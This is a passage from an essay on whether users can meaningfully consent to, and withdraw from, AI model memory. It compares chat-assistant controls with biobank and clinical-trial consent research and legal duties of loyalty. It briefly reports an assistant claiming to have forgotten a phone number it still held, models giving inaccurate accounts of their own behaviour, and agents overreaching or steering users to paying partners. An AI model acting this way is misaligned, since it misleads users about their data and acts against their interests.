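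Ursin and colleagues invited 573 of these people to talk about their decision, and eight came. They worried about commercial use, surveillance, and a consent so broad that they couldn't tell what it allowed. The participants who had stayed shared many of these worries, but unlike those who left, they expected HUNT to refuse anything improper. One man had written to HUNT with questions before he withdrew and found the reply arrogant.

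Most of the people who had withdrawn gave HUNT new samples when it recruited again a few years later. Ursin and colleagues see strong signs that these people had misunderstood the letter. They may have thought they had to reply to stay.

Others stay because they would lose something by leaving. Iseselo and Tarimo (2024), in *Comprehension of informed consent and voluntary participation in registration cohorts*, interviewed 20 sex workers in Dar es Salaam who had joined a study that was preparing for an HIV vaccine trial. The women knew they could leave at any time, but they thought they would first have to explain why. They also expected to lose the health insurance, free condoms and medical check-ups that came with the study, and one said there would be no one left to listen to her.

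No research rule forbids this loss. International guidelines protect only the benefits "to which he or she would otherwise be entitled", and the women had no claim to the check-ups before they joined. But tests for some infections cost money elsewhere, so a woman who couldn't pay had a strong reason to stay. A study assistant had chosen the interviewees, and the interviewer worked on the trial's quality control, so women who felt trapped may not have said so.

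A low withdrawal rate can mean that people are content, that they haven't got round to leaving, or that they don't know they can. In the Swedish biobank where fewer than a third of participants knew about the right to withdraw, a low rate would be poor evidence of satisfaction. The Newcastle figures are better evidence because nurses there checked at each appointment that the person still agreed. Rates are hard to compare, though, because biobanks seldom publish them, as Broekstra and colleagues found.

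The right to withdraw has value even when few people use it. In the survey *Cancer patient perceptions on the ethical and legal issues related to biobanking*, 62.6% of patients wanted to be able to withdraw at any time. Earlier research had found that some participants saw no reason to withdraw but wanted the option kept for people who did.

### Joan tries to withdraw

Joan has one advantage over the women in Dar es Salaam, because she can change her settings without explaining herself. Suppose she uses ChatGPT and decides in December that it should no longer know about her brother's debts. Several controls look as if they would remove this information. The table shows what each one does, according to OpenAI's current help pages. Not every account has all of them.

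| What Joan does | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the debts less often | The chat, file or email that mentioned them |
| Turns memory off | ChatGPT stops using memory to personalise answers | Her past chats, and limited use of context for safety in rare high-risk cases |
| Turns off only the use of past chats | OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from them for deletion within 30 days | The chats themselves and her saved memories |
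| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT no longer uses that note | The chat behind it, and possibly a log of the note for up to 30 days |
| Deletes a chat | It leaves her account at once and OpenAI's systems within 30 days, with some exceptions | Any memory or file that ChatGPT saved separately from it |
| Chooses "Delete and turn off memory" | OpenAI deletes what the summary shows and turns memory off | Her past chats |

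Turning memory off resembles the first two levels of withdrawal from a biobank, because it stops the visible use but keeps the stored material. No single control deletes both a saved memory and the chat it came from. To remove every record of her debts, Joan has to delete the saved memory and the chat where she first mentioned them. Then she has to look for other mentions in the memory summary, her other current and archived chats, the files in her library and any connected app, such as her email. If she made a budget spreadsheet with the assistant's help, the saved file remains after she deletes the chat, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

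She may have forgotten some of these places, and she didn't create most of the notes on purpose. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found, much as Dash and colleagues had, that fewer than 5% followed a direct request from the user. She could also lose something she wants to keep by deleting a chat. The conversation about her brother's debts may contain the only draft of a letter to her landlord, and OpenAI cannot restore a deleted chat.

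Joan can turn memory back on whenever she likes, whereas withdrawal from a biobank is usually permanent. This makes it easier to try going without memory, but turning it back on may undo her earlier deletions. If she does so in spring, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats still in her history. It could record her brother's debts again, and she would have to notice the new note and delete it.

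People who wanted an assistant to forget something have described similar trouble. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) collected 179 incidents from 146 American users. Some couldn't find the right control or the right conversation. Others did nothing, because they didn't know what would work or thought it was too late. Several deleted the information or asked the assistant to forget it more than once, and were still unsure whether it was "truly gone".

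Besides the information about health, religion and politics that the law treats as sensitive, they wanted assistants to forget their low opinions of themselves, quarrels with friends or colleagues, and facts that were harmless in one form and risky in another. A person might be happy for an assistant to remember that he works in technology, but not that he is looking for another job while still employed.

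Some people in Xu and colleagues' survey had shared more than they meant to while they were upset, short of sleep or drunk. Withdrawal was their first chance to think clearly about what they had shared. The survey recruited only people who had wanted an assistant to forget something, so it can't show how common the experience is, but it is good evidence of what happens to people who try to make an assistant forget.

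### What the provider keeps

When Joan deletes a chat, it disappears from her screen before it disappears from OpenAI's systems. The company may keep it for longer than 30 days for security or legal reasons, or if it has already separated the chat from her account.

The legal exception affected many people in 2025. In the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted. VentureBeat reported that users were surprised to learn that OpenAI had been keeping their deleted and temporary chats since mid-May. According to OpenAI, its duty to keep new chats under the order ended on 26 September. A user who deleted a chat that June had followed the instructions correctly, but the chat stayed on the company's systems.

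By default, Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months, and a user can change this to three months, three years or never. She can also delete chats at any time. But if a human reviewer has read a chat to help improve Google's services or keep them safe, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if she deletes it.

She can keep future chats away from most reviewers by turning off the "Keep activity" setting. Google then keeps new chats with her account for 72 hours, though staff may still review some for safety. But she can accidentally undo this protection by sending feedback about a bad answer, because Google also collects the last 24 hours of her chats and may keep them for up to three years. Someone complaining that the assistant was wrong about her brother would probably not expect this.

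Google says that it disconnects chats from the user's account before it sends them to outside reviewers. German researchers do something similar when participants ask them to delete only their names, dates of birth and other identifying details. This protects people, but it also gets in the way of withdrawing consent, because nobody can find and delete a person's record once it can't be linked to them.

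The protection is also incomplete. Valentin and colleagues call their version "de facto" anonymisation because they can't rule out that someone could identify a person from samples or scans. A chat may be even easier to trace. After Google removes the link to Joan's account, the text might still mention her brother's name, her manager and her town.

Training is the closest parallel to a biobank's finished analysis. During training, software slightly adjusts billions of numbers inside a model, and each text affects many of them. The model has no separate entry for Joan that an engineer could delete. The surest way to remove her influence would be to train the model again without her chats, which would be extremely expensive for one person. Turning off "Improve the model for everyone", the setting that lets OpenAI train on her chats, protects only what OpenAI has not yet used.

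More than a third of the people Malki and colleagues surveyed thought a setting like this would also remove what a model had already learned. Biobank participants may hope for something similar, but they can read in their leaflet that it won't happen. Language models also differ from medical research because they sometimes repeat passages of the text they learned from, whereas a published average cannot reproduce one person's medical record. A model is more likely to repeat a text that appears many times than one of Joan's emails, but the possibility gives her a reason to care whether the model keeps what it learned from them.

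### The cost of leaving

Joan could have turned memory off on the day she accepted it and lost nothing. By December the assistant has stored how she likes her letters to sound, when her bills are due and why she avoids early meetings. If she turns memory off then, she has to explain all this each time or accept generic answers. So the larger the profile grows, the more she loses by withdrawing her consent.

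Losing personalised answers does not punish a user for withdrawing consent, because those answers depend on facts she has asked the assistant to forget. The provider would be punishing her if it also took away something that works without memory, such as the assistant itself. Copilot's single workplace switch is an intermediate case, because an employee who turns it off to stop the software learning from her Teams chats also loses the assistant's memory.

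Changing to another company's assistant is difficult for a similar reason. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) reports on a March 2026 workshop on personal memory, held with the Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and Amazon's cloud business. It describes memory systems that each company defines for itself and that do not work together. The companies best able to build a detailed memory also gain the most when users can't take it elsewhere. The workshop's organisers expect leaving to become harder if a few AI companies come to hold most people's memories.

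They propose a store of memories that the user controls. An assistant would request from it the facts needed for a particular task, and the user could cut off that assistant's access at any time. In their example, a girl named Alice switches maths-learning programs and lets the new one see only how well she has mastered the maths and how she prefers to learn. Such a store would make withdrawal much easier for Joan, because she could stop one company from using her memories without losing them herself.

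It would be only a partial answer, because an assistant could keep a copy of whatever it had already received. Earlier versions failed to catch on, partly because people had to run the storage themselves. The organisers also point out that a useful standard must separate what a person has said from what a model has concluded about her. Joan would want a new assistant to know that she sleeps badly, but not to inherit an old assistant's mistaken conclusion that the debts are hers.

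Users can now, to some extent, take their chats with them when they switch assistants. Google's privacy notice for Gemini covers chats that people import from other AI platforms. But importing only copies the chats, so unless Joan also deletes the originals, two companies will hold her conversations instead of one.

### Why people keep the default

None of the company documents or studies cited here gives the number of users who switch memory off, though the companies could work it out from their own records. The nearest evidence is about other controls. In Malki and colleagues' survey, fewer than a third of users had ever deleted their chat history, and far fewer had used the setting that stops training. Neither result shows what people would do about memory, which is more obviously useful to them than training is.

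According to Popular Science, memory is on by default in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. People tend to keep default settings, and not only because they like them. Changing a setting takes at least a little effort. Some people read the default as the company's recommendation, and others never learn that they had a choice. People also tend to mind losing something they already have more than never getting it, which makes them more likely to keep a feature that is already on.

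HUNT's letter shows how much a default can decide the result. The biobank counted silence as agreement, so it kept about 98% of the samples. If it had counted silence as refusal, it would have lost the samples of everyone who did not reply. The share of people who actually wanted researchers to study their genes was probably somewhere between these extremes, but the biobank could not learn it from the replies. Even the 1,187 withdrawals are an unreliable count of objectors, because many of the people who replied seem to have misunderstood.

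People can leave a default in place because they don't know about it, even without inertia. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026) reports that 53% of 1,944 American adults polled in June 2026 did not know, or were not sure, that companies use people's chatbot conversations for training. DuckDuckGo is a search company that competes by promising privacy, so it had an interest in the result, and PPC Land (2026) notes that it did not weight the answers to match the population. Malki and colleagues found more awareness among regular users in the UK. By either result, many people can't have decided to allow training, because they didn't know it was happening.

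A default can also protect people. Xu and colleagues built a system named FENCE that checks each conversation for 15 kinds of information, such as health, money and family, and keeps any matching conversation out of the assistant's memory. The assistant can still use what the user says to answer her at the time. All 15 kinds are protected at first, and the user can turn off protection for any she wants the assistant to remember.

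Fifteen people tried FENCE and an ordinary memory page on the same task and said FENCE was easier to use and trust. The task was a made-up scenario based on something each person had wanted an assistant to forget, and each session lasted about an hour, including questionnaires and an interview. Over months, some people might tire of an assistant that kept forgetting their families. They might switch off most of the protection, or leave it on because it was the default, and a provider would again have trouble telling agreement from habit.

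### What no setting reverses

Suppose Joan deletes the saved memories, the chats, the spreadsheet and the summary, turns memory off and waits 30 days. She still believes she was right to stop lending her brother money, and she still hasn't rung him since October.

A person who leaves a drug trial can't undo the doses she has taken either, but doctors can test her blood and treat any harm they find. Nobody can test Joan's opinion of her brother for the assistant's influence, and there is no obvious treatment, since she doesn't think anything is wrong.

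Some influence wears off on its own. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, most of the change that an AI had made to people's political opinions had gone five to ten months later. Those people had argued about a policy in one conversation and then gone back to their lives. But Joan has acted on her change of mind by no longer ringing her brother. He has noticed and become colder, which gives her a new and real reason to keep her distance. She would still have that reason if the provider deleted every record of her.

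If she opened a temporary chat to get a fresh opinion about her brother, she would still ask in the terms she has come to use. In March she might have written "How can I help my brother with his debts?", and in December she might write "How do I say no to a brother who keeps asking for money?" The assistant would have no notes about her, but her December question would already assume that she should refuse him.

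Thorough deletion also has a drawback that biobank participants don't face. If Joan later wanted to know how the assistant had changed her mind, she would need its notes and answers, which she has deleted. If she keeps them so that she can check, the provider keeps them too. She could save a copy of her chats before deleting them, but it wouldn't show which notes the software had added to her questions before the model answered them.

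## Would a better consent process solve the problem?

Joan can delete much of what the provider holds about her, but she can't easily undo a change in how she thinks. It would help if she understood the agreement before she made it and had chances to reconsider it as her profile grew. Medical researchers have been testing clearer ways to explain trials since the 1960s, and some of them do improve understanding.

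### What has helped in medical research

*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) covers 39 randomised trials that tested 54 ways of improving a consent procedure up to September 2010.

| Method | Times tested | Significantly improved understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Longer discussion | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| Rewritten or redesigned form | 22 | 9 (41%) |
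| Quiz with a second chance or corrections | 3 | 1 (33%) |
| Video, audio or computer presentation | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Other methods | 7 | 2 (29%) |

Twenty of the 54 methods worked, but that count depends partly on the size of each trial. A new video that raised scores from 69% to 73% among 261 people counted as a success. An extra talk with staff raised scores more, from 66% to 75%, but didn't count because chance could have produced that difference in a group of only 20 American parents.

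Some of the gains were large. A phone call from a nurse raised cancer patients' scores from 66% to 83%. In the successful quiz trial, older volunteers who got anything wrong repeated the quiz up to three times, and the average rose from 69% to 89%. Putting an ordinary form on a computer screen did not improve scores.

Redesigned consent forms seem to help less when people have a real decision to make. Understanding improved in eight of the 15 tests with imaginary studies, but in only one of the seven with real studies. That test changed the enrollment rule rather than the wording, by having 44 new mothers opt out of a study instead of opting in.

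Better forms also helped more when no staff were present, perhaps because staff can make up for a bad form. Joan had nobody to ask, so she might gain more from a good form than a hospital patient would, if she read it.

Better explanations seldom put people off joining a trial. Enrolment dropped in only one study, where doctors used a checklist to make sure they told cancer patients everything, and the patients' understanding scores rose from 62% to 74%. Providers have some reason to worry less that a clearer explanation will lose them users, though people who understand an assistant's memory might react differently from people who understand a trial.

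### Three versions of one form

Emanuel and colleagues had 334 participants read about a stroke prevention trial. They started with a 21-page consent form that the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb had used in 30 countries, and rewrote it as a 14-page form with shorter words and sentences, tables of risks and a timeline of clinic visits. They also made a three-page form modelled on a summary that the US Food and Drug Administration proposed in 2024.

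| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Estimated reading time | 31 minutes | 17½ minutes | 6 minutes |
| Average score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Identified the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Understood randomisation | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Found the form too long | 39.8% | 12.1% | 16.1% |

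Readers of the shortest form did not do significantly better overall than readers of the longest. The short and medium forms were both written at about an 11-year-old's reading level, so plain language alone can't explain why the medium form did better. The short form probably left out information people needed, since about 15% of its readers wanted to know more about the study's procedures, compared with 3% of the long form's readers.

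People with postgraduate degrees did better than people with less education whichever form they read, so the medium form did not close that gap. It also did not change how well informed people felt, since about 95% felt well informed in every group.

The participants were healthy adults imagining a trial, and they had good reasons to read carefully. They knew the researchers would test their understanding, each page had a timer, and they couldn't go back. Three-quarters said they had read the form carefully or very carefully. But the students who joined the fictitious network NameDrop spent about a minute on its policy, if they opened it at all. An AI company could copy everything good about the 14-page form and still find that hardly anyone spent 17 minutes reading it.

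### Asking before saving

Unlike a paper form, an assistant can ask about a single fact when it comes up. If Joan mentioned her brother's debts and the assistant asked whether to remember them, she would know what she was agreeing to and could answer in a second. Copilot and Claude already do this for some memories.

Asking users to approve each saved note would take few questions, although the usual objection is that people would tire of them. Dash and colleagues counted an average of about 32 saved notes per user, from at least 90 days of use. One question per note would have meant, on average, no more than about one every three days of use. Some people would have been asked many more, and a system that keeps rewriting a summary of the user has far more changes to ask about.

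It is less certain that people would answer carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in software, supervise an AI agent, a program that acts on someone's behalf. During a simulated day the agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the person had requested, such as reading private messages to help with a trip. One group decided on every action. In another, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the person. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information.

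| | Asked about every action | Model chose what to ask | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions that went ahead | 40% | 46% | 60% |

People who had written their own rules got the least protection from them. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and when asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. All three groups reported a strong sense of control.

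Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later than everyone else, so the comparison wasn't fully random. Some unrequested actions were also harmless, like phoning the airport to confirm a flight. Still, the result doesn't fit a simple fatigue explanation, because the people who answered the most questions let the fewest actions through. Their session lasted only about 11 minutes, though, and fatigue might take weeks to appear. A user who has chosen "ask me first" may feel she has already protected herself, and then approve whatever the assistant asks.

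### Asking before using

Permission to keep a fact is different from permission to use it later. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) distinguishes permission to keep a memory, to use it in a particular situation, and to mention it. The paper draws on interviews with 14 users of AI companions and other virtual characters, eight of them specifically about memory. In two cases, an accurate memory no longer fit the situation. One person's companion asked "are you okay?" two days after a low mood, while the user was happily singing karaoke. Another person wanted an iced drink and was reminded to avoid cold things, advice that had applied earlier.

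One interviewee wanted the companion to ask before using a memory. Others cared more about a list they could inspect and correct. Asking can do the harm it is meant to prevent. For example, if Joan is planning a birthday dinner and the assistant asks whether it may take her brother's debts into account, it has already brought up the debts.

Guo and colleagues wrote instructions that tell a model to choose among four ways of handling each memory. It can ignore the memory, let it shape the answer silently, mention it, or first ask the user a question that doesn't reveal the content. They point out that letting a memory shape the answer silently still counts as using it, so a user who has forbidden a topic has not allowed this either. But the model still receives the forbidden memory and may not follow the instructions.

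Two AI models, not companion users, judged the results. They compared answers written with and without the instructions in 80 invented situations, and both rated the instructed answers better overall, by 15 and 23 percentage points. The two models often disagreed, and each seemed to give higher ratings to models from its own maker, so this is weak evidence about what people would want.

### Rules for whole topics

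A rule covering a whole category of information would spare Joan most of these questions. Xu and colleagues' system, FENCE, would keep the conversation about her brother's debts out of memory and, by default, remove it from her chat history after 24 hours.

The 15 people who tested FENCE did badly with ordinary controls. Only three found the page for managing memories, while seven asked the assistant to forget. With FENCE, 12 had a clearer idea of what the system would remember and why, although it did not reliably reduce mental effort. Only four wanted all 15 kinds of information protected, which suggests that a setup screen can get people to make a real choice instead of accepting the default.

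The software also has to recognise the topics. On 1,300 test messages, the best model found 94% of the cases the researchers had labelled sensitive, but about a third of the cases it flagged did not have that label. A correct label can still give the wrong result. One tester pointed out that a writer might want the assistant to remember a fictional character's traumatic past, and that a single private remark could keep a conversation containing months of unrelated work out of memory.

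Judging each memory separately is even harder. *ConMem* (2026) describes a system that decides whether a memory is appropriate to keep by simulating how it might affect future conversations. It correctly judged 75% of 1,079 memories from artificial dialogues. When appropriate and inappropriate memories counted equally, its accuracy was 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A user who writes her own rule may also misread it. *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You* (Tonni, 2026) gives the example of someone who buys a desk for a temporary workspace and wants the assistant to remember the purchase only for that purpose. A settings page might illustrate the rule with one use it allows, such as suggesting a matching shelf, and one it blocks, such as concluding that the buyer generally prefers pale wood. But a rule that let the assistant use the purchase for any task, including furnishing a new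 home, would give the same two results, so the buyer could not tell from the preview whether the rule was limited to the temporary workspace.

Such previews fail because they show too few examples to identify the rule. In the simplest version, the assistant either may or may not state the fact when asked, and it may use the fact for recommendations on any task, only on the same task, or not at all, which makes six possible rules. Two yes-or-no examples can produce only four patterns of answers, so they can't distinguish all six rules, but three well-chosen examples can. Of the 39 previews the page could show for this rule, 36 use the blocked example on something that every rule blocks, so that example doesn't help distinguish the rules.

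Twenty classmates and friends of the researchers chose a rule for the desk, saw a preview of this weak kind, and predicted what their rule would do in two new cases. Ten got at least one prediction wrong or weren't sure. None of those ten said the results matched what they wanted, compared with nine of the other ten. The sample was tiny, people took a median of 41 seconds, and nobody saw a better preview for comparison.

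### Showing what the system worked out

A consent form cannot list in advance everything an assistant will infer, but software can show people the inferences as they become possible. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Ghost of the past*, built MemoAnalyzer, a browser add-on that opens after each answer and shows what a model could infer about the user from past messages and memories. It marks more sensitive inferences in red and less certain ones in fainter colours, and users can click an inference to see and edit the words behind it.

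Thirty-six people tried MemoAnalyzer over five days, alongside ordinary ChatGPT memory and a version they managed by hand. Twenty-nine of them said MemoAnalyzer's pop-ups made them more aware of private information. Tasks took about 460 seconds with MemoAnalyzer and 426 with ordinary memory, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers then had GPT-4o infer what it could from the conversations and memories of 25 participants. It found about 22% less private information than with ordinary memory, but only about 5% less than when people managed their memories by hand. Even users who saw a warning after every answer left most of the private information in place. Some of them must have decided that the information didn't matter or that the answer was worth it, which is reasonable once they have seen the inference.

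### Checking and renewing

A short quiz could catch the misunderstandings that matter most. Before turning memory on, the assistant might ask Joan whether starting a new chat erases what it knows about her, and correct her if she says yes. *Consent Understanding and Verification for Personalized Assistive Systems*, by Jaggi, Carli and colleagues, describes a similar design for health assistants. The agreement is divided into sections with summaries and examples, and users who answer a question wrongly have to review the section and answer again. The assistant later asks more questions from time to time to check that they still understand.

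Jaggi and colleagues do not report testing their design with users, and they have not settled when and how often to ask for consent. The design also has a serious flaw for a general assistant, which would stop working if the user rejected any section or withdrew consent later. Joan would understand the agreement better but have less freedom to refuse it.

Repeated checks are one part of dynamic consent, which medical researchers developed as an alternative to a single signature. *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026) describes it as a continuing process in which people choose which data they share and for what purposes, see how others use the data, and change their minds at any time. It suits an assistant well because the profile keeps growing. If the provider asked Joan again in December, she could look at nine months of real notes.

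Most of the doubts concern how much effort consent takes. Pakianathan, Islambouli and colleagues (2026), in *Designing and Evaluating Granular Consent for Data Sharing in Cardiac Disease Prevention*, showed seven heart patients two consent screens. One presented all the choices together, and the other let patients decide step by step which recipient got which data. The patients rated the two about equally for effort and control. Most preferred the detailed version, but they wanted the process to take less time.

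Most of the volunteers were happy to share freely with doctors and researchers, but several wanted finer control over sharing with insurers and policymakers. Seven people who already tracked their own health are weak evidence, but a provider could vary the detail of its consent questions in a similar way. It might ask Joan one simple question about using her notes to answer her, and more detailed ones about advertising, staff who read chats, or connected companies.

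Renewing consent can also cover data that users have already shared. In Xu and Li (2026), *From Fragmentation to Integration*, users gave a high ranking to an idea for an agent that periodically asks about their privacy preferences and then adjusts what they have already shared, as far as it can. But *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that other recipients may have already stored the data, and that another company's agent may continue to act as if it still had permission.

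### How much convenience is at stake

Every extra question, and every memory that Joan refuses, has a drawback for her, though it may be smaller than companies suggest. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions they had recently asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both answers, but it had access to the person's memories for only one. The researchers had 821 judgments from 87 people after removing careless responses.

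| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories as much as possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The researchers picked questions for which memory substantially changed the answer and told people to leave out sensitive information, so the figures don't measure how useful memory is in ordinary use, where it often makes little difference or saves someone from explaining the same project again. But a more cautious assistant that used fewer memories would not obviously have given these people worse answers.

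Some researchers would have software decide for users to save them the effort. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) argues that agents request more data than anyone can reasonably judge, and proposes predicting a person's decisions from those of similar users. Software can predict such choices fairly well. A model trained on the comparisons of answers predicted 73% of people's clear preferences between answers with and without memory.

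When ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again three days later, they preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. A prediction could be a sensible default for trivial memories, and a person can authorise software to decide within limits she understands. Without that authorisation, the prediction is only a good guess about what Joan would have said.

### An assistant that explains its own influence

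The simplest way to deliver any of these explanations is through the assistant, which can answer questions at any hour. A computer may also explain them well. In a small trial that Nishimura and colleagues include, 18 healthy volunteers understood a consent form about as well after an interactive program explained it (42%) as after a person did (39%).

But the program in that trial was explaining somebody else's study. An assistant that asks Joan for permission to remember her is speaking for a company that may want her to agree, and she already trusts it with her problems. Jaggi and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that handles consent could use persuasion, and they want it to record what it said and how, so that others can check. Medical researchers have a similar conflict of interest when they explain trials to the people they are recruiting. In one trial, a neutral person sat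 in on the conversation. This didn't improve understanding, but the trial measured only knowledge, not whether anyone felt pressured to agree.

A provider could reduce the problem by writing one explanation, having outsiders check it, and showing it unchanged to every user. That would work for facts about storage, but not if Joan asked whether the assistant had changed her mind about her brother. The model would have to work out an answer from her notes and chats, and its answer could influence her again.

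A language model can also give a convincing account of its own behaviour that doesn't match what caused it. Xu and colleagues therefore want the software around the model to produce the record of what it saved and why. One of their testers asked the assistant to forget a phone number, and it said it had. The tester then asked for the number, which was still visible in the chat, and didn't believe the assistant when it claimed not to remember it.

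### What a better process can't reach

The easiest problems to fix are mistakes about how memory works. A quiz can correct a user who thinks a new chat erases everything, a prompt can ask her before the system saves a health problem, and a yearly renewal can remind her of a permission she has forgotten. Defaults are also easy to change, and a provider could leave memory off until the user chooses. Most of the designs described here would be cheap to add.

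Even if Joan fully understood the explanation, other problems would remain. A provider can't tell her about long-term effects on her opinions that nobody has measured. By the time she was asked to renew her consent in December, the assistant would already have shaped her views, and she would have more to lose by refusing. She still couldn't check whether the software was following the rules she had chosen.

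No consent process between Joan and her provider could cover her brother either, because she can agree to the assistant remembering her own sleep but can't agree on his behalf to it remembering him. The assistant may hold notes on his debts, and it has also affected him through Joan, who stopped lending him money on its advice. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* raises the same question about agents, which can affect people who have never used them.

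## What can protect users where consent falls short?

Joan can't check whether her assistant keeps to the rules she chose, and she can't consent on her brother's behalf. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about what further protection people need in such cases. Some think they need little, since people already accept imperfect information when they buy a phone or join a supermarket's loyalty scheme. Others would check that the terms are fair, put duties on the provider whatever users agree to, or let outsiders decide which practices are acceptable.

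### Leaving the choice to users

In *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (2026), Daniel Castro argues for leaving most of these choices to users. He is president of the paper's publisher, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that technology companies help to fund. He thinks autonomy depends on being able to get things done as well as on freedom from influence, and that people with too much information and too little time need help getting things done. An assistant that remembers Joan's diet and writing style saves her attention, while constant requests for permission use it up. Castro would therefore consider relaxing some existing consent requirements.

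He also points out that earlier fears about personalisation faded. In the 2000s, campaigners called the radio tags retailers were testing "spy chips", and critics warned that loyalty cards would expose people's private lives. Similar tags now open hotel doors and pay road tolls, and most shoppers decided the cards' discounts were worth it. People tell pollsters they worry about their data but pay for services that use it.

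Castro supports some rules. He wants users to be able to see and delete what a system remembers and take their profile to another service, and he wants regulators to act against manipulation and discrimination. His principle is to "regulate harmful outcomes, not memory, learning, or personalization itself".

He warns that stricter rules have drawbacks, citing evidence that investment in European technology start-ups fell after the GDPR took effect and that companies delayed AI features in Europe. Some of this evidence is weak. His source for the fall in investment is a 2019 review that he co-wrote, and one study he cites on how privacy rules benefit large platforms examined a rule that Apple set for iPhone apps, not a law. Companies did delay features, but Gemini's memory reached the UK about eight months after its first launch, so the rules only postponed it.

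The best objection is that regulators can act on a harmful outcome only if somebody notices it. Charges on a stolen card show up on a bank statement, but Joan's colder feelings towards her brother aren't recorded anywhere, and she doesn't regard them as harm. Continued use doesn't prove that people have weighed the trade-off either, because many users never chose to turn memory on. Still, Castro's approach suits much of what an assistant remembers, because users don't need a regulator to protect them from, for example, a note that they cook without nuts.

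### Fair terms without full understanding

In *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011), the bioethicist Franklin Miller and the philosopher Alan Wertheimer argue that a researcher may go ahead if she has treated the participant fairly and responded reasonably to his expression of consent. Faden and Beauchamp hold that valid consent requires a participant to authorise research with real understanding. That would mean researchers wrong everyone who joins a trial with a therapeutic misconception (confusing research with ordinary medical care), even if they explained the trial well, which Miller and Wertheimer find hard to believe.

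Their reason is that consent involves two people, and its rules have to be fair to both. A researcher can't see into a participant's mind, so she needs some way of knowing when she may proceed. Similarly, most people accept that a tenant who signs a fair lease after a clear explanation is bound by it, even if he wasn't paying attention.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks people expect too much of consent. In *Some Limits of Informed Consent* (2003), she argues that nobody can give complete and fully specific consent, because agreeing to something under one description doesn't mean agreeing to everything that follows from it. She thinks the main purpose of asking for consent is to assure people that nobody has deceived or coerced them. She would let people decide how much information they receive and give them a real chance to change their minds.

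O'Neill also points out that patients routinely tell doctors about their relatives' illnesses without the relatives' consent. The doctor's duty of confidentiality is the relatives' main protection. Joan's brother hasn't been asked for consent either, but a software company doesn't owe him a doctor's duty.

On these views, a short, honest offer of a memory feature could be enough. Joan wouldn't have to understand how the software selects notes, as long as the terms were fair and she could easily leave.

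It is hard to decide who should judge whether the terms are fair. In medicine, an ethics committee has usually approved a trial before any participant hears about it, but a provider writes its own terms and can change them. A provider may also find it hard to show that it was reasonable to treat a click as consent. A researcher who has explained a trial carefully may have no sign that a particular participant misunderstood her, but an online company can measure how long people spend on its terms. If most of them spend seconds, it knows that their clicks are weak evidence that they understood.

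### A duty of loyalty

Another approach is to require providers to act in users' interests, whatever users have agreed to. In a 2014 post on his blog, Balkinization, the American law professor Jack Balkin suggested treating online services as "information fiduciaries". The law requires a fiduciary, such as a lawyer, to put another person's interests first. Balkin's proposal would limit a company's right to use customers' data against them and require it to consider whether its practices create a conflict of interest. He later described duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty, which would still apply when the company passed the data to another business.

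The law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog define loyalty more precisely in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022). The duty they propose would mainly forbid companies from designing digital tools or using data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them.

Solove (2024) argues in *Murky Consent* that this would work better than improving consent. He calls most privacy consent a fiction, and warns that a more convincing fiction can do more harm. His example is the pop-ups that ask people to accept cookies, the small files websites use to recognise visitors. People click to make the pop-up go away, and the company gains a record of express consent that may encourage it to do more with the data. When companies only assumed consent, they had some reason to be careful. The same could happen with assistants, since a provider that gave Joan a quiz and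 a yearly renewal would have much stronger evidence of her consent if she complained.

Solove would keep consent, because without it governments would have to decide on countless uses of data, and some people are happy to trade their data for a discount. But he would treat most privacy consent as "murky", a weak licence that comes with four duties. A company would have to ask without trickery and in a way that suits the risk. It could not use data in ways people wouldn't reasonably expect, put its own interests before theirs, or expose them or society to unreasonable risk.

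The duty about expectations would change current practice substantially. Solove writes that many privacy laws let a company train AI on its customers' data if it adds a sentence to its privacy notice or asks them to tick a box. Under his rule, neither would be enough if people didn't reasonably expect that use. A provider that wanted to use Joan's notes about her manager to choose adverts would have to show that people expect this of an assistant, however many had clicked "agree".

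Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, apply the idea to AI agents that act for people. They argue that telling users about a conflict of interest isn't enough, because users can't see the options an agent passed over. For example, an agent might book an expensive hotel that pays the agent's maker, without mentioning a cheaper one with better reviews. They would require companies to disclose such payments and bar them from steering users towards partners at the users' expense. Companies would also need a user's informed consent to use their data for anything beyond the task, such as advertising or training, and the user's approval before an agent takes certain high-stakes actions.

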